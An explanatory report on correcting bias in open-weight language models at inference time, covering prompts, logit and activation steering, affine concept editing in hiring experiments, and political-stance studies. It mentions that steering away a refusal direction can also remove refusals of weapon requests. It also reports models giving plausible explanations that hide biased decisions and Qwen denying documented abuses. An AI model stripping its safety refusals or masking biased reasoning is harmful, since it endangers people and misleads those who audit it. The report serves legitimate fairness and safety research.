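# Correcting bias in open-weight language models at inference time: how far deployers can move a model from its developer's defaults, and what follows for safety

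## What a deployer of an open-weight model can change

Inference-time bias correction means changing how a trained language model answers, to remove a slant, an unfairness or a gap in its output, without training the model again. It depends largely on open-weight models. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. When the organisation that trained a model (its developer) publishes the weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and alter it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with closed models such as Anthropic's Claude, which run on a system the company oversees. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot see most of what people do with them.

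The deployer is whoever runs the model and sets its instructions and software, such as an airline with a customer-service chatbot or a hobbyist with a graphics card. The end user is the person who types to the chatbot. The developer's default is how the model behaves when nobody has tried to change it. A deployer who dislikes that default can rewrite the model's instructions, change the probabilities from which it picks each word, or change the numbers inside it while it computes. All of these changes happen at inference time, when the finished model produces an answer.

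### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts every token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old. The numbers inside the layers are the activations, and the list that passes from one layer to the next is the residual stream. After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, written z. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

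P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Suppose a recruiter asks whether to interview an applicant, and the only possible tokens are "No", with a logit of 2.0, and "Yes", with a logit of 1.0. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the model answers "No" 73% of the time and "Yes" 27% of the time. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. An early token can shape much of what follows, since the most likely continuation after "No" is a justification for rejecting the applicant.

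### Where the defaults come from

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) follows political opinions through the stages of training OLMo 3, one of the few models whose developers have published their training data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of web documents. This takes 90% of the base model's computation, and training on a smaller, more carefully filtered collection takes the other 10%. Supervised fine-tuning then uses worked examples to teach the model to answer in dialogue. In preference training, the model sees better and worse answers to the same request and learns to make the better ones more probable.

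Most of the documents had no political content, but in every dataset that Ceron and colleagues sampled, left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. In OLMo 3's main pretraining collection, 3.84% of documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly (r = 0.88) with the models' stances. Most base models already showed the pattern before fine-tuning, and it persisted afterwards. A correlation over eight issues does not establish that the documents caused the models' stances. Language models classified the documents, and on a test set of news articles they missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones. This error would make the imbalance look smaller than it is.

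If this is right, a model's political default comes mostly from the text it was trained on, and no single rule in the model produces it. Developers can also create a default on purpose by fine-tuning a model to avoid a subject. A deployer usually cannot tell from the answers alone whether a default was deliberate.

### Changing the prompt

The easiest thing to change is the text that the model reads. A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the conversation that applies throughout it. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system prompt that tells a model to provide healthy recipes. An end user who asks what to cook then gets healthy suggestions and usually can't see why. In commercial services, the developer's instructions take precedence over the deployer's, and the deployer's over the end user's. A deployer who runs the weights writes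 the whole system prompt, and the developer's only remaining influence is the behavior it trained into the model. The deployer can also insert documents from a search system for the model to use in its answers.

Writing a prompt requires no mathematics or access to the model's internals, but a prompt works only as far as the model follows it. Neumann and colleagues cite studies in which models struggled to enforce complex constraints, particularly in long conversations, and *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) notes that statements of values in a system prompt do not always affect behaviour. A prompt can also have effects that its writer did not intend. Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models which of 50 demographic groups they were dealing with, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six showed more bias in how they described groups when the information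 was in the system prompt. These models were closed, so the size of the effect may differ in open-weight ones.

### Changing the probabilities of the next word

Decoding-level steering leaves the prompt alone and acts at the very end of the computation, between the logits and the draw. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes its general form as

z' = z + λs

where z is the model's own logit for a token, s is a score that the deployer's software gives to that token, and λ sets how much the score counts. In the recruiter's example, let λ be 1 and let the software give "Yes" a score of 1.5 and "No" a score of 0. The logits are now 2.0 for "No" and 2.5 for "Yes", and the probabilities become 38% and 62%. The model computed exactly what it computed before, but its usual answer has flipped. In terms of odds, adding 1.5 to a logit multiplies the odds of that token by exp(1.5),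 or about 4.5.

The scores can come from a list of favoured words, a classifier that predicts how a sentence will turn out, or a comparison between two other models, one with the wanted quality and one with its opposite. Camargo points out that watermarking systems, which leave a statistical signature in generated text, already shift token probabilities this way at large scale. The technique therefore works in ordinary production software.

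Camargo proves that a deployer can, in principle, choose scores that turn the model's next-token probabilities P into any desired probabilities Q exactly, provided that the model gives every wanted token at least some chance. The required score is s = (1/λ) log(Q/P). An even split between "Yes" and "No" requires a relative boost of exactly 1.0 to "Yes". The proof assumes that the deployer already knows the right probabilities at every step of every answer, and a deployer who knew them would hardly need the model. Practical scores are cruder. A fixed bonus for "Yes", for example, gives unqualified applicants the same boost as applicants whom the model treated unfairly.

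### Changing the activations

Activation steering intervenes earlier, inside the layers. The deployer's software pauses at a chosen layer, adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, and lets the remaining layers carry on from there:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at that layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The usual way to find v is to collect two sets of prompts that differ in the quality of interest, record the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other:

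v = mean of h over the wanted examples − mean of h over the unwanted examples

*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes this difference of means as the most widely used method.

A real activation holds thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two prompts with the wanted behaviour produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2), and two prompts with the opposite behaviour produce (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference, (3, 1). A new question produces the activation (1, 2). For simplicity, assume that no further layers follow and that the two numbers are the logits of "Yes" and "No". Without steering, the model answers "Yes" 27% of the time. Adding the steering vector at strength α = 0.5 changes the activation to (2.5, 2.5), which makes the two answers equally likely.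 At α = 1 the activation becomes (4, 3), and the model answers "Yes" 73% of the time. At α = −1 it becomes (−2, 1), and "Yes" falls to about 5%.

The vector also raised the second number, although the deployer wanted to change only the first. The two sets of prompts differed in both, and subtraction keeps every difference between them. In a real model, that extra component might affect an answer's tone, its fluency, or how readily the model declines a request. Careful researchers try to remove such accidental differences in advance. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), which used multiple-choice questions, shuffled whether the wanted answer was "A" or "B", because otherwise the vector might have captured only a preference for a letter.

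Methods differ in how they derive the vector and where they add it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the common ones. Activation Addition derives the vector from a single pair of prompts and adds it at one position in the text. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position as the model generates text. Inference-Time Intervention acts on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, and is designed specifically to improve truthfulness.

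In a real model, many layers usually follow the one the deployer alters. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the effect of a fixed vector depends on both the activation it is added to and how later layers process the result. The same vector can change one answer a lot and another very little, which is one reason steering vectors are often unreliable.

### Weight edits

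A deployer can also change the model's parameters by fine-tuning it on new examples, training a small add-on that modifies its layers, or editing selected weights directly. This produces a new model file that runs without special software and that the deployer can publish for others to download. Inference-time steering, by contrast, lasts only while the deployer's software applies it. The deployer can adjust its strength or turn it off for each request, and the original model stays unchanged.

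Steering a model in software differs less from changing its weights than it seems to, because a vector added at every position with constant strength could be stored in the model file as extra parameters and produce identical answers. The practical difference lies mostly in fine-tuning, which adjusts many weights at once to fit a set of examples, while the training process determines how each one changes. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Although neither was trained on politics, both copies moved well away from the original model's political answers, usually to similar positions with no clear lean either way. Steering can have side effects too,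 as the two-number example shows, but a deployer can remove them by setting α to zero.

### Who can do what

Someone who uses a chatbot on a website controls only their own messages and any personal settings the service offers. A business that pays for access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, can normally also write the system prompt and adjust some sampling settings. Whoever runs the model can also access its activations and weights. The table shows these levels of access alongside the running costs, which Camargo compares qualitatively.

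| Intervention | What it changes | Added cost while running | Who can normally use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text the model reads | Grows with the length of the prompt | API customers; whoever runs the weights |
| Decoding-level steering | The probabilities of the next token | Low to moderate | Whoever runs the weights; API customers only where the provider offers it |
| Activation steering | The numbers inside the layers | Low to moderate | Whoever runs the weights |
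| Weight edit | The parameters | None beyond running the model | Whoever has a copy of the weights |

Only the party that runs an open-weight model can directly change its activations and weights. Many businesses rent such models from hosting companies, so they have the same control as any other API customer. Unlike customers of a closed model, however, they can leave, download the same weights and run the model themselves.

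### How widely people use open-weight models

This question matters more now that businesses have moved quickly to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Chinese open-weight models had grown from under 2% of "global usage" in late 2024 to more than 45% by June 2026. The figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of competing models.

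OpenRouter's own research supports the starting point. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the platform's records up to November 2025. Chinese open-weight models' weekly share was as low as 1.2% in late 2024, reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025 and averaged 13% over the year. By November 2025, all open-weight models together made up about a third of the traffic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, citing CNBC, reports that Chinese models had exceeded 30% in every week since 8 February 2026 and at times reached 46%. The 45% in the CBS report therefore looks like a high reading for the first half of the year. The share kept growing afterwards, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens among the platform's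 top nine models in the week to 22 November, or 53%.

OpenRouter counts only requests that pass through OpenRouter, so none of these figures should be called "global usage". They leave out developers' own services, the big cloud platforms and companies that run models on their own machines. The 2026 figures from The Decoder and Yicai Global also cover Chinese models in general, some of which may be closed, although Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) found in July that the five most used models on the platform were all Chinese and open-weight. Free offers also raise the totals. In an April copy of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), the second and third most used models were free.

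Download counts give more information about who holds the weights. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times. Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounted for 942 million downloads, and 69% of the fine-tuned and adapted versions that appeared in February 2026 were based on Qwen. CBS News puts Qwen at more than 3 billion downloads by August, while Fortune (2026) wrote in the same month only that it had passed one billion, so the totals evidently depend on what each source counts. None of these totals measures the number of users, since an automated test can download the same small model thousands of times, while a company that serves millions of customers may download it once.

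Price explains much of the shift. Fortune lists DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, at $0.14 per million input tokens, compared with $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Large consumer companies are among the adopters. According to CBS News, Uber Eats has said its search and delivery functions run "on a Qwen backbone", and Airbnb's chief executive has said his company's customer-service chatbot relies heavily on Qwen. Companies that adopt these models also adopt the developer's defaults, unless they change them.

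### Three faults that go by the name of bias

"Bias" covers several complaints about these defaults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. One is that a model treats groups of people unequally. Neumann and colleagues separate representational bias, in which a model describes a group in stereotyped or demeaning terms, from allocative bias, in which its answers steer jobs, loans or other resources away from that group. A fairly clean way to look for allocative bias is to change only the name or the stated group in an otherwise identical application and see whether the decision changes.

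Political slant is harder to define, because people disagree about what counts as neutral. For this reason, Ceron and colleagues prefer the word "stance" to "bias", which suggests something that needs correcting. A researcher can measure whether a model supports a policy and how consistently it does so. But the deployer has to choose, and defend, whether the model should support the policy half the time, support it as often as the voters of some country do, or decline to take sides.

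Withheld or falsified facts are different because they can be checked against sources outside the model. When CBS News asked Qwen whether there were forced labour camps for Uyghurs in China, it said there were none, although human rights organisations, governments and international bodies have documented them. It often declined to answer questions about the killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989. A refusal at least lets the end user know that something is missing, unlike a confident falsehood. Correcting either problem means getting the model to state what happened, which can work without further training only if the model has already learned the facts.

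### Four tests of a reliable correction

A deployer who has applied a correction needs to know whether it changes the output as intended. Averages can mislead, because a steering vector that works on average may have no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular examples, as Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. In hiring, a correction could close the average gap between two groups by favouring some applicants unfairly and leaving others as badly off as before. It also helps to check whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixed the vector and its strength before the test and compared the results with those of random vectors of equal length.

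The correction must also work on new inputs. People usually build one from a few hundred examples in a single format, often multiple-choice questions, but end users write long messages, change the subject and switch languages. A vector extracted under one system prompt may also lose its effect under another.

A correction also has to preserve the model's other abilities. Strong steering can reduce bias but leave the text too incoherent to use. Researchers therefore run the corrected model on standard tests of reasoning, coding and instruction-following and compare its scores with the original model's.

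Finally, a correction has to preserve the model's safety behaviour. The model should still refuse to help with a weapon or a fraud, and should not start refusing harmless requests. General ability tests will not reveal this damage, because a model that has lost its refusals can reason and write code as well as before. The danger is greatest when the deployer is trying to correct a refusal. Braun cites evidence that models represent refusal as a direction in their activations. If a model uses much the same direction to avoid a question about Tiananmen Square as it does to turn down a request for a nerve agent, a deployer who weakens the first refusal also weakens the second.

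## Removing race and gender bias from hiring decisions

Researchers can test a model for allocative bias in hiring by changing only the name on an application and comparing the model's decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used this test to compare prompts that forbid discrimination with a change to the model's activations. The prompts worked in a simple test but often failed when the job description contained realistic detail, whereas the activation change still mostly worked.

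### The hiring experiment

Karvonen and Marks varied the names and pronouns on each of 111 real CVs from the information technology sector to signal a Black or White, male or female applicant. They prompted each model to act as a screening agent and answer "Yes" or "No" on whether to interview the applicant. Bias here means the difference between two groups' interview rates, in percentage points. The open-weight models were Google's Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B, and Mistral Small 24B ("B" means billion parameters). The main commercial models were GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

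Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal consequences and forbade favouring or disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest gave several paragraphs of fairness principles. When the prompt had no information about the employer, the average racial gap stayed below 2 points in every open-weight model.

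Karvonen and Marks then added realistic detail to the prompts. In one version, they named Meta as the employer, listed the job's locations and quoted the company's careers page on its culture. Mistral's average racial gap rose from 2 to 11.6 points and Gemma-3 12B's reached 10.3, even though the prompts still contained the anti-bias instructions. The commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. In another version, they named General Motors and told the model to accept only about the top 10% because more than 200 people had applied for 10 interviews. Some combinations of model, job description and instruction produced gaps of 15 points. The gaps that appeared with realistic detail consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

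Asking the models for reasons did not expose the bias. When the commercial models had to write a short explanation before answering, the racial gap in the Meta version disappeared, but it came back when Karvonen and Marks added the top-10% rule. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. They also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's identity. In one case the model accepted "Tamika Williams", describing the skills from her government career as transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly because of his government and military experience. Either explanation looks reasonable, so an employer who read only one would have no reason to suspect bias.

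### Why the anti-bias prompts stopped working

Karvonen and Marks did not identify a single cause of the bias. They suspected Meta's language about diversity, but deleting it left gaps of similar size in the commercial models. A description of a job at Palantir in Texas produced the same preferences. No instruction worked best for every model. The warning against discrimination in both directions held Mistral's racial gap to 4.1 points, while the other three instructions left gaps of 13 to 15 points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same warning left a gap of 10.8 points, compared with 6.2 points under the short legal reminder.

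Acceptance rates may partly explain why the gaps were larger in the Meta version. In the simple test, the open-weight models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants, which left few borderline applicants whose outcome a name could change. In the Meta version, the two models with the largest gaps, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, accepted only 40% and 54%. The other two still accepted about 80%, with gaps of 2.1 and 3.9 points. The models may therefore already have had a preference that the simple test did not reveal. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini accepted only about 80% of applicants in the simple test, which left room for a gap, yet its average racial gap was under 1 point.

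A deployer should therefore test for bias with the exact prompt and job description it will use, and with a realistic share of rejections. Rejections were too rare in the General Motors version, where the four open-weight models accepted between 59% and 77% of applicants on average despite the top-10% rule.

### Affine concept editing

The activation change that Karvonen and Marks used is called affine concept editing. A prompt tells the model to ignore race and gender, whereas affine concept editing gives every applicant the same value on an internal measure of each. It has four steps:

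1. At every layer, take the difference of means, as for a steering vector, between texts about two groups, such as Black and White applicants.
2. Divide each number in this difference by how much that number normally varies, so that a few naturally large ones do not dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
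4. When the model processes a real application, measure how far each activation lies along u and replace that amount with b.

As a formula, the last step is

h' = h − (h·u − b)u

where h is the original activation and h·u is its score along the direction, found by multiplying the matching numbers in h and u and adding the results. Karvonen and Marks applied this at every layer and every token, with one direction for race and another for gender.

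Suppose that each activation contains only two numbers and that the direction for race is u = (0.6, 0.8). One applicant's activation is (1, 3), which scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0. Another's is (−1, 2), which scores 1.0. If these scores are also the averages of their groups, the midpoint is 2.0. The first applicant scores 1.0 above the midpoint, so the software subtracts u once and gets (0.4, 2.2). The second scores 1.0 below the midpoint, so the software adds u once and gets (−0.4, 2.8), and both applicants now score 2.0.

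Their activations still differ because the edit changes only the component along u. The applicants keep their original scores of −1.0 and −2.0 at right angles to u. Ideally, this remaining difference reflects their skills and experience.

Adding an ordinary steering vector would not close the gap. It shifts every activation by the same amount, so it might turn scores of 3.0 and 1.0 into 2.0 and 0.0. Setting both scores to zero would close the gap, but zero may be far from any value the model normally produces. In early trials, this simpler method worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

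Karvonen and Marks took their directions from short, machine-written scenarios instead of CVs, to test whether the directions would work on a different kind of text. An earlier study they describe gave them reason to doubt it. Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed race-related activations from two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, but this cut bias by only about half and worked poorly when the prompt format changed.

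### Results and costs by model

Affine concept editing reduced the gaps, averaged over the four instructions, to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. The table gives the results for the Meta version. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects.

| Model | Average racial gap, before → after | Largest race or gender gap left under any one instruction | Applicants accepted, before → after | Change in MMLU score |
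|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → 0.6 | 4.1 | 39.7% → 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → 0.5 | 1.4 | 79.6% → 79.3% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.9 → 0.5 | 1.8 | 83.1% → 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 5.4 | 53.5% → 67.0% | −3.71 |

The averages look better than the individual results because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B slightly favoured Black applicants under three of the four instructions. Under the instruction about hidden assumptions, it favoured White applicants by 2.7 points, so the average was close to zero. Under that instruction, the gap in favour of women also grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points. Each group had about 220 applications, so 5.4 points is only about 12 applications and may partly be chance. But an employer uses one prompt, and the average over four is weak evidence of how that prompt will perform.

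The edit also worked when the CV contained no name. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the CVs and signalled race through membership of a college alumni network, either that of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or that of Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. Before the edit, the models favoured Howard and Morehouse applicants by up to 7.6 points on average. Removing names, the usual way to anonymise a CV, would not have corrected this bias. Afterwards, every average gap was below 2.5 points, even though the directions used in the edit came from scenarios that did not use colleges to signal race. The edit slightly overcorrected Gemma-3 12B, which then favoured Georgetown and Emory applicants under all four instructions, by 2.1 points on average.

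General performance fell only slightly for three of the models, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on MMLU. The changes in acceptance rates matter more to an employer. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, and Mistral's results fit this explanation. Its racial gap narrowed because it accepted fewer Black applicants for interviews. Their acceptance rate fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, while the rate for White applicants stayed between 33% and 34%.

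Gemma-3 12B is an exception. Before the edit, it accepted 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants. Afterwards, it accepted 67% of both. Removing a preference for one group should not raise the acceptance rate for both. In the General Motors version, its acceptance rate rose from 59% to 74%, further from the 10% specified in the prompt.

A misplaced midpoint could explain this. The midpoint came from the machine-written scenarios, and the same value might not be neutral when the model reads a CV. The edit would then treat both groups alike but push every decision towards "Yes".

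### Where a neutral point comes from

*Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) encountered a similar problem when studying gender stereotypes. It asked eight open-weight models to name the gender suggested by a sentence, then compared the probabilities of female words such as "she" with those of male words such as "he". It used the results to calculate a gender direction in each model's activations, giving more weight to sentences that produced a stronger lean toward one gender. It then removed the component along this direction from each input's activations at a single layer.

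The bias score is the typical size of the difference between the female and male probabilities, so zero means the model favors neither. It fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo 12B, but only from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo-2 7B. The test sentences were of the same kind as those used to find the direction.

Cyberey and colleagues next applied the direction to a different task, in which the smallest model, Qwen-1.8B, filled in the missing pronoun in a sentence about someone's job. Most of the new sentences scored as more female on the internal direction than the model's answers were, so the edit corrected male-leaning answers too little. Recalculating the neutral point from a third of the new examples helped, but making the edit 50% stronger did not.

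A deployer who corrects a hiring model may also need a sample of its own applications to set the midpoint. The sample would not need race or gender labels if the deployer already had the directions, because Cyberey and colleagues simply averaged the activations of the new examples.

### Steering only when a detector finds bias

Affine concept editing changes how the model processes every application, including those it would have treated fairly. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid this by steering only when it detects bias. A small classifier uses the activation at the end of the question, in one of the model's middle layers, to estimate the probability that the answer will be unbiased. If the estimate is below 50%, the software adds a steering vector calculated from 110 pairs of biased and unbiased answers. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged.

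Without worked examples in the prompt, FairSteer raised the accuracy of six models by 11 to 25 points on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. The models had 7 to 13 billion parameters. In one BBQ question, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old have a meeting scheduled, and the model must say who forgot about it. The correct answer is that there is not enough information.

BBQ is a favourable test for FairSteer, because Li and colleagues also used BBQ questions to train the detector, calculate the vector and choose the layer. Accuracy also rose by 8 to 37 points on UNQOVER, a separate set of questions. But FairSteer lowered scores by at most 1.5 points on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a less stereotyped one. The models started between 68 and 72, and a score of 50 means no overall preference. FairSteer therefore seems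 to affect how a model answers questions much more than how it ranks sentences.

Hiring decisions would be harder for such a detector. In the BBQ example, a classifier can learn to recognise that naming the older person is a biased answer. Rejecting Todd Baker looks biased only because the same model accepted Tamika Williams with the same CV. A detector that sees one application at a time would have to infer from the activations how the model would have treated the same CV under a different name.

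### Strengthening an instruction

Since a deployer may see an anti-bias prompt fail, another option is to give the prompt more weight. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, run the model twice for each token, once with a chosen piece of text in the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two sets of logits shows how that text affects the answer. They then multiply this difference by λ and add it to the result:

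z' = z(with) + λ(z(with) − z(without))

Suppose a sentence about equal treatment raises the logit of "Unknown" from 1.0 to 1.5. At λ = 2, the logit becomes 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5. At λ = 0, the sentence has its ordinary effect, and at λ = −1 the model answers as if the sentence were absent. The method roughly doubles the computation. Very large values of λ produced garbled text in experiments by He and colleagues.

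He and colleagues added the sentence "All people should be treated equally regardless of age", or its equivalent for other attributes, to BBQ questions and gave it increasing weight. When a question lacked the information needed to answer it, two models, T0pp and Mistral-7B, became more accurate, and they became less biased on most subjects. However, accuracy fell when the question did contain the answer. For example, if the text states that the grandson was struggling with a phone app, "the grandson" is a correct answer to who was uncomfortable with the phone, and "Unknown" is wrong. They suggest that the sentence about equality may have obscured this evidence. In a separate test, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused more requests to associate words with particular groups.

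In hiring, a stronger instruction could make a model more cautious about stereotypes but could also make it overlook relevant facts about an applicant. He et al. tested general questions, so their results do not show whether a higher λ would make the prompts that failed for Karvonen and Marks work.

### Dialect

Dialect, like names and pronouns, can signal an applicant's background. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines a related bias in six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received the beginning of a tweet in African American English and a choice of two continuations, one in the same dialect and one in Standard American English. In the final test, the unmodified models chose the matching dialect between 30% and 44% of the time.

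To correct this, the researchers subtracted the average activations for standard English from those for African American English, using 7,000 pairs of tweets. To choose which layers to steer, they disrupted the dialect features in the input with random noise, then restored the activations one layer at a time. They steered the four layers whose restoration did the most to make the model match the dialect.

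Steering raised the share of matching answers by 18 to 24 points, to between 50% and 66%. Fine-tuning a small add-on raised it by 6 to 12 points, and context-aware decoding, which is closely related to Context Steering, by 3 to 7. The match rate for tweets in standard English changed by at most 3 points, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests by at most 2.5. The clearest side effect was in Phi-3, which became worse at predicting ordinary standard English text (its perplexity rose by 19%).

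A writing assistant should respond to the user's dialect, but a hiring model should usually ignore it. Another test, closer to hiring, measured how often a model assigned the same sentiment to both dialect versions of a tweet. For Llama-3.1-70B, agreement rose from 51% to 65%, so more than a third of tweets still received a different label when only the dialect changed.

### Equal treatment and fair decisions

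Affine concept editing comes close to ensuring that changing an applicant's name does not change the model's decision. This helps applicants whom the model would otherwise have rejected because of their name, but it does not establish that the decisions are fair in other respects. The section on legal responsibility discusses whether it satisfies an employer's legal duties.

Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White, male and female applicants. They did not test for bias involving other ethnic groups, age, disability or pregnancy, and an edit that equalises treatment by race need not affect any of these. Bias can also remain between combinations of the groups they did test. Suppose a model accepts 60% of White men and Black women but 40% of White women and Black men, and the four groups are the same size. The acceptance rate is then 50% for each race and each gender. Cyberey and colleagues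 warn that methods that use a single direction can miss this problem. Karvonen and Marks report race and gender gaps separately, so their results cannot rule it out.

The edit may also leave traces of race elsewhere in the activations. Karvonen and Marks note in their review of earlier work that removing every trace a linear classifier could find requires the two groups to have identical average activations. Their edit makes the groups equal along only one direction, so the averages can still differ along others. In the two-number example, the applicants ended with the same score on u but different scores at right angles to it. If that difference came partly from race, the model could still use it. Dialect is a plausible source of such a difference. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that prejudice against the dialect persisted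 in language models even after training had reduced their more overt racial bias.

The edit might also weaken information that is relevant to the job. It worked in the college experiment because the direction for race also captured a clue that was not a name. The directions for race and gender might likewise capture relevant experience that the model associates with either, such as research on sickle-cell disease or years of work in a women's health clinic. Because the edit replaces every applicant's score along the direction, it would weaken this information along with the bias. Karvonen and Marks did not test for this, and MMLU would not reveal it. He and colleagues used a different method, but the drop in accuracy they found on answerable questions shows that a bias correction can do this kind of harm.

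Testing whether the correction makes decisions worse requires knowing which decisions were correct. *No Training Wheels* (Gupta, Sethi and Sethi, 2025) subtracts a bias vector from a classifier's activations and reports higher accuracy for the group on which the classifier had performed worst. Accuracy could be measured because the tasks, such as identifying hair colour in photographs, had correct answers. The CVs in the hiring experiment had none, so the experiment could not distinguish a good model from one that accepted applicants at random, which would also have shown almost no racial gap. To distinguish them, an employer would need an independent measure of merit, such as assessments by several experienced recruiters or the later job performance of the people it hired.

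## Moving a model's political answers

Unlike hiring decisions, political answers have no agreed minimum standard, so researchers have mostly measured how far a prompt or a steering vector shifts a model's answers to a political questionnaire. Prompts alone can shift them a long way, especially in larger models. There is much less evidence that a deployer can get balanced answers in ordinary conversation.

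### Where models start

The most common questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements on subjects such as globalisation, punishment and religion. Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each statement, but there is no neutral option. The website scores the answers on two axes from −10 to 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

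Most models score in the libertarian-left quarter. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the test to seven open-weight models in 14 languages. In all three model families, the larger versions gave more left-leaning and libertarian answers, perhaps because they reproduce the slant of their training text more faithfully. English answers were among the most libertarian-left. In Turkish, the smaller of two Aya-Expanse models scored in the authoritarian-right quarter.

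A model's position also depends on how the researcher asks. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and option order for each model and persona. Changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), rephrasing the prompt moved Mistral-7B's average position on the social axis by 1.5 points. These shifts are small on a 20-point scale, but they could easily reverse the order of two models with similar defaults.

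The scoring also creates problems. The website does not publish its scoring rule, so Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random sets of answers and worked it out from the results. Only 18 statements count towards the economic score, compared with 43 for the social score. A model that ignores the statements and always picks the first option, "Strongly disagree", scores zero on economics but 4.36 points towards authoritarianism. One that answers at random scores near the centre on average. Gemma 3 1B looked centrist for this reason. Its individual answers leaned libertarian-left half the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

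### Twelve personas and seven models

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) used such prompts to measure how far a deployer can move a model without changing its weights. The study tested seven models through an API in May 2026. Only DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 and Kimi K2 have open weights. The closed models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview, although Alibaba publishes the weights of many other Qwen models.

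Each persona was a system prompt of 70 to 250 words, with sentences such as "You believe...". The twelve personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian), each at three strengths from moderate to radical. A thirteenth condition had no persona. Under each condition, each of the seven models answered 70 statements ten times, for a total of 63,700 answers. The models chose from five labels, including a neutral one. The quiz is similar to the Political Compass Test but scores four axes from 0 to 100. A score of 100 means furthest left on the economic axis and most progressive on the social axis, which are the two main ones.

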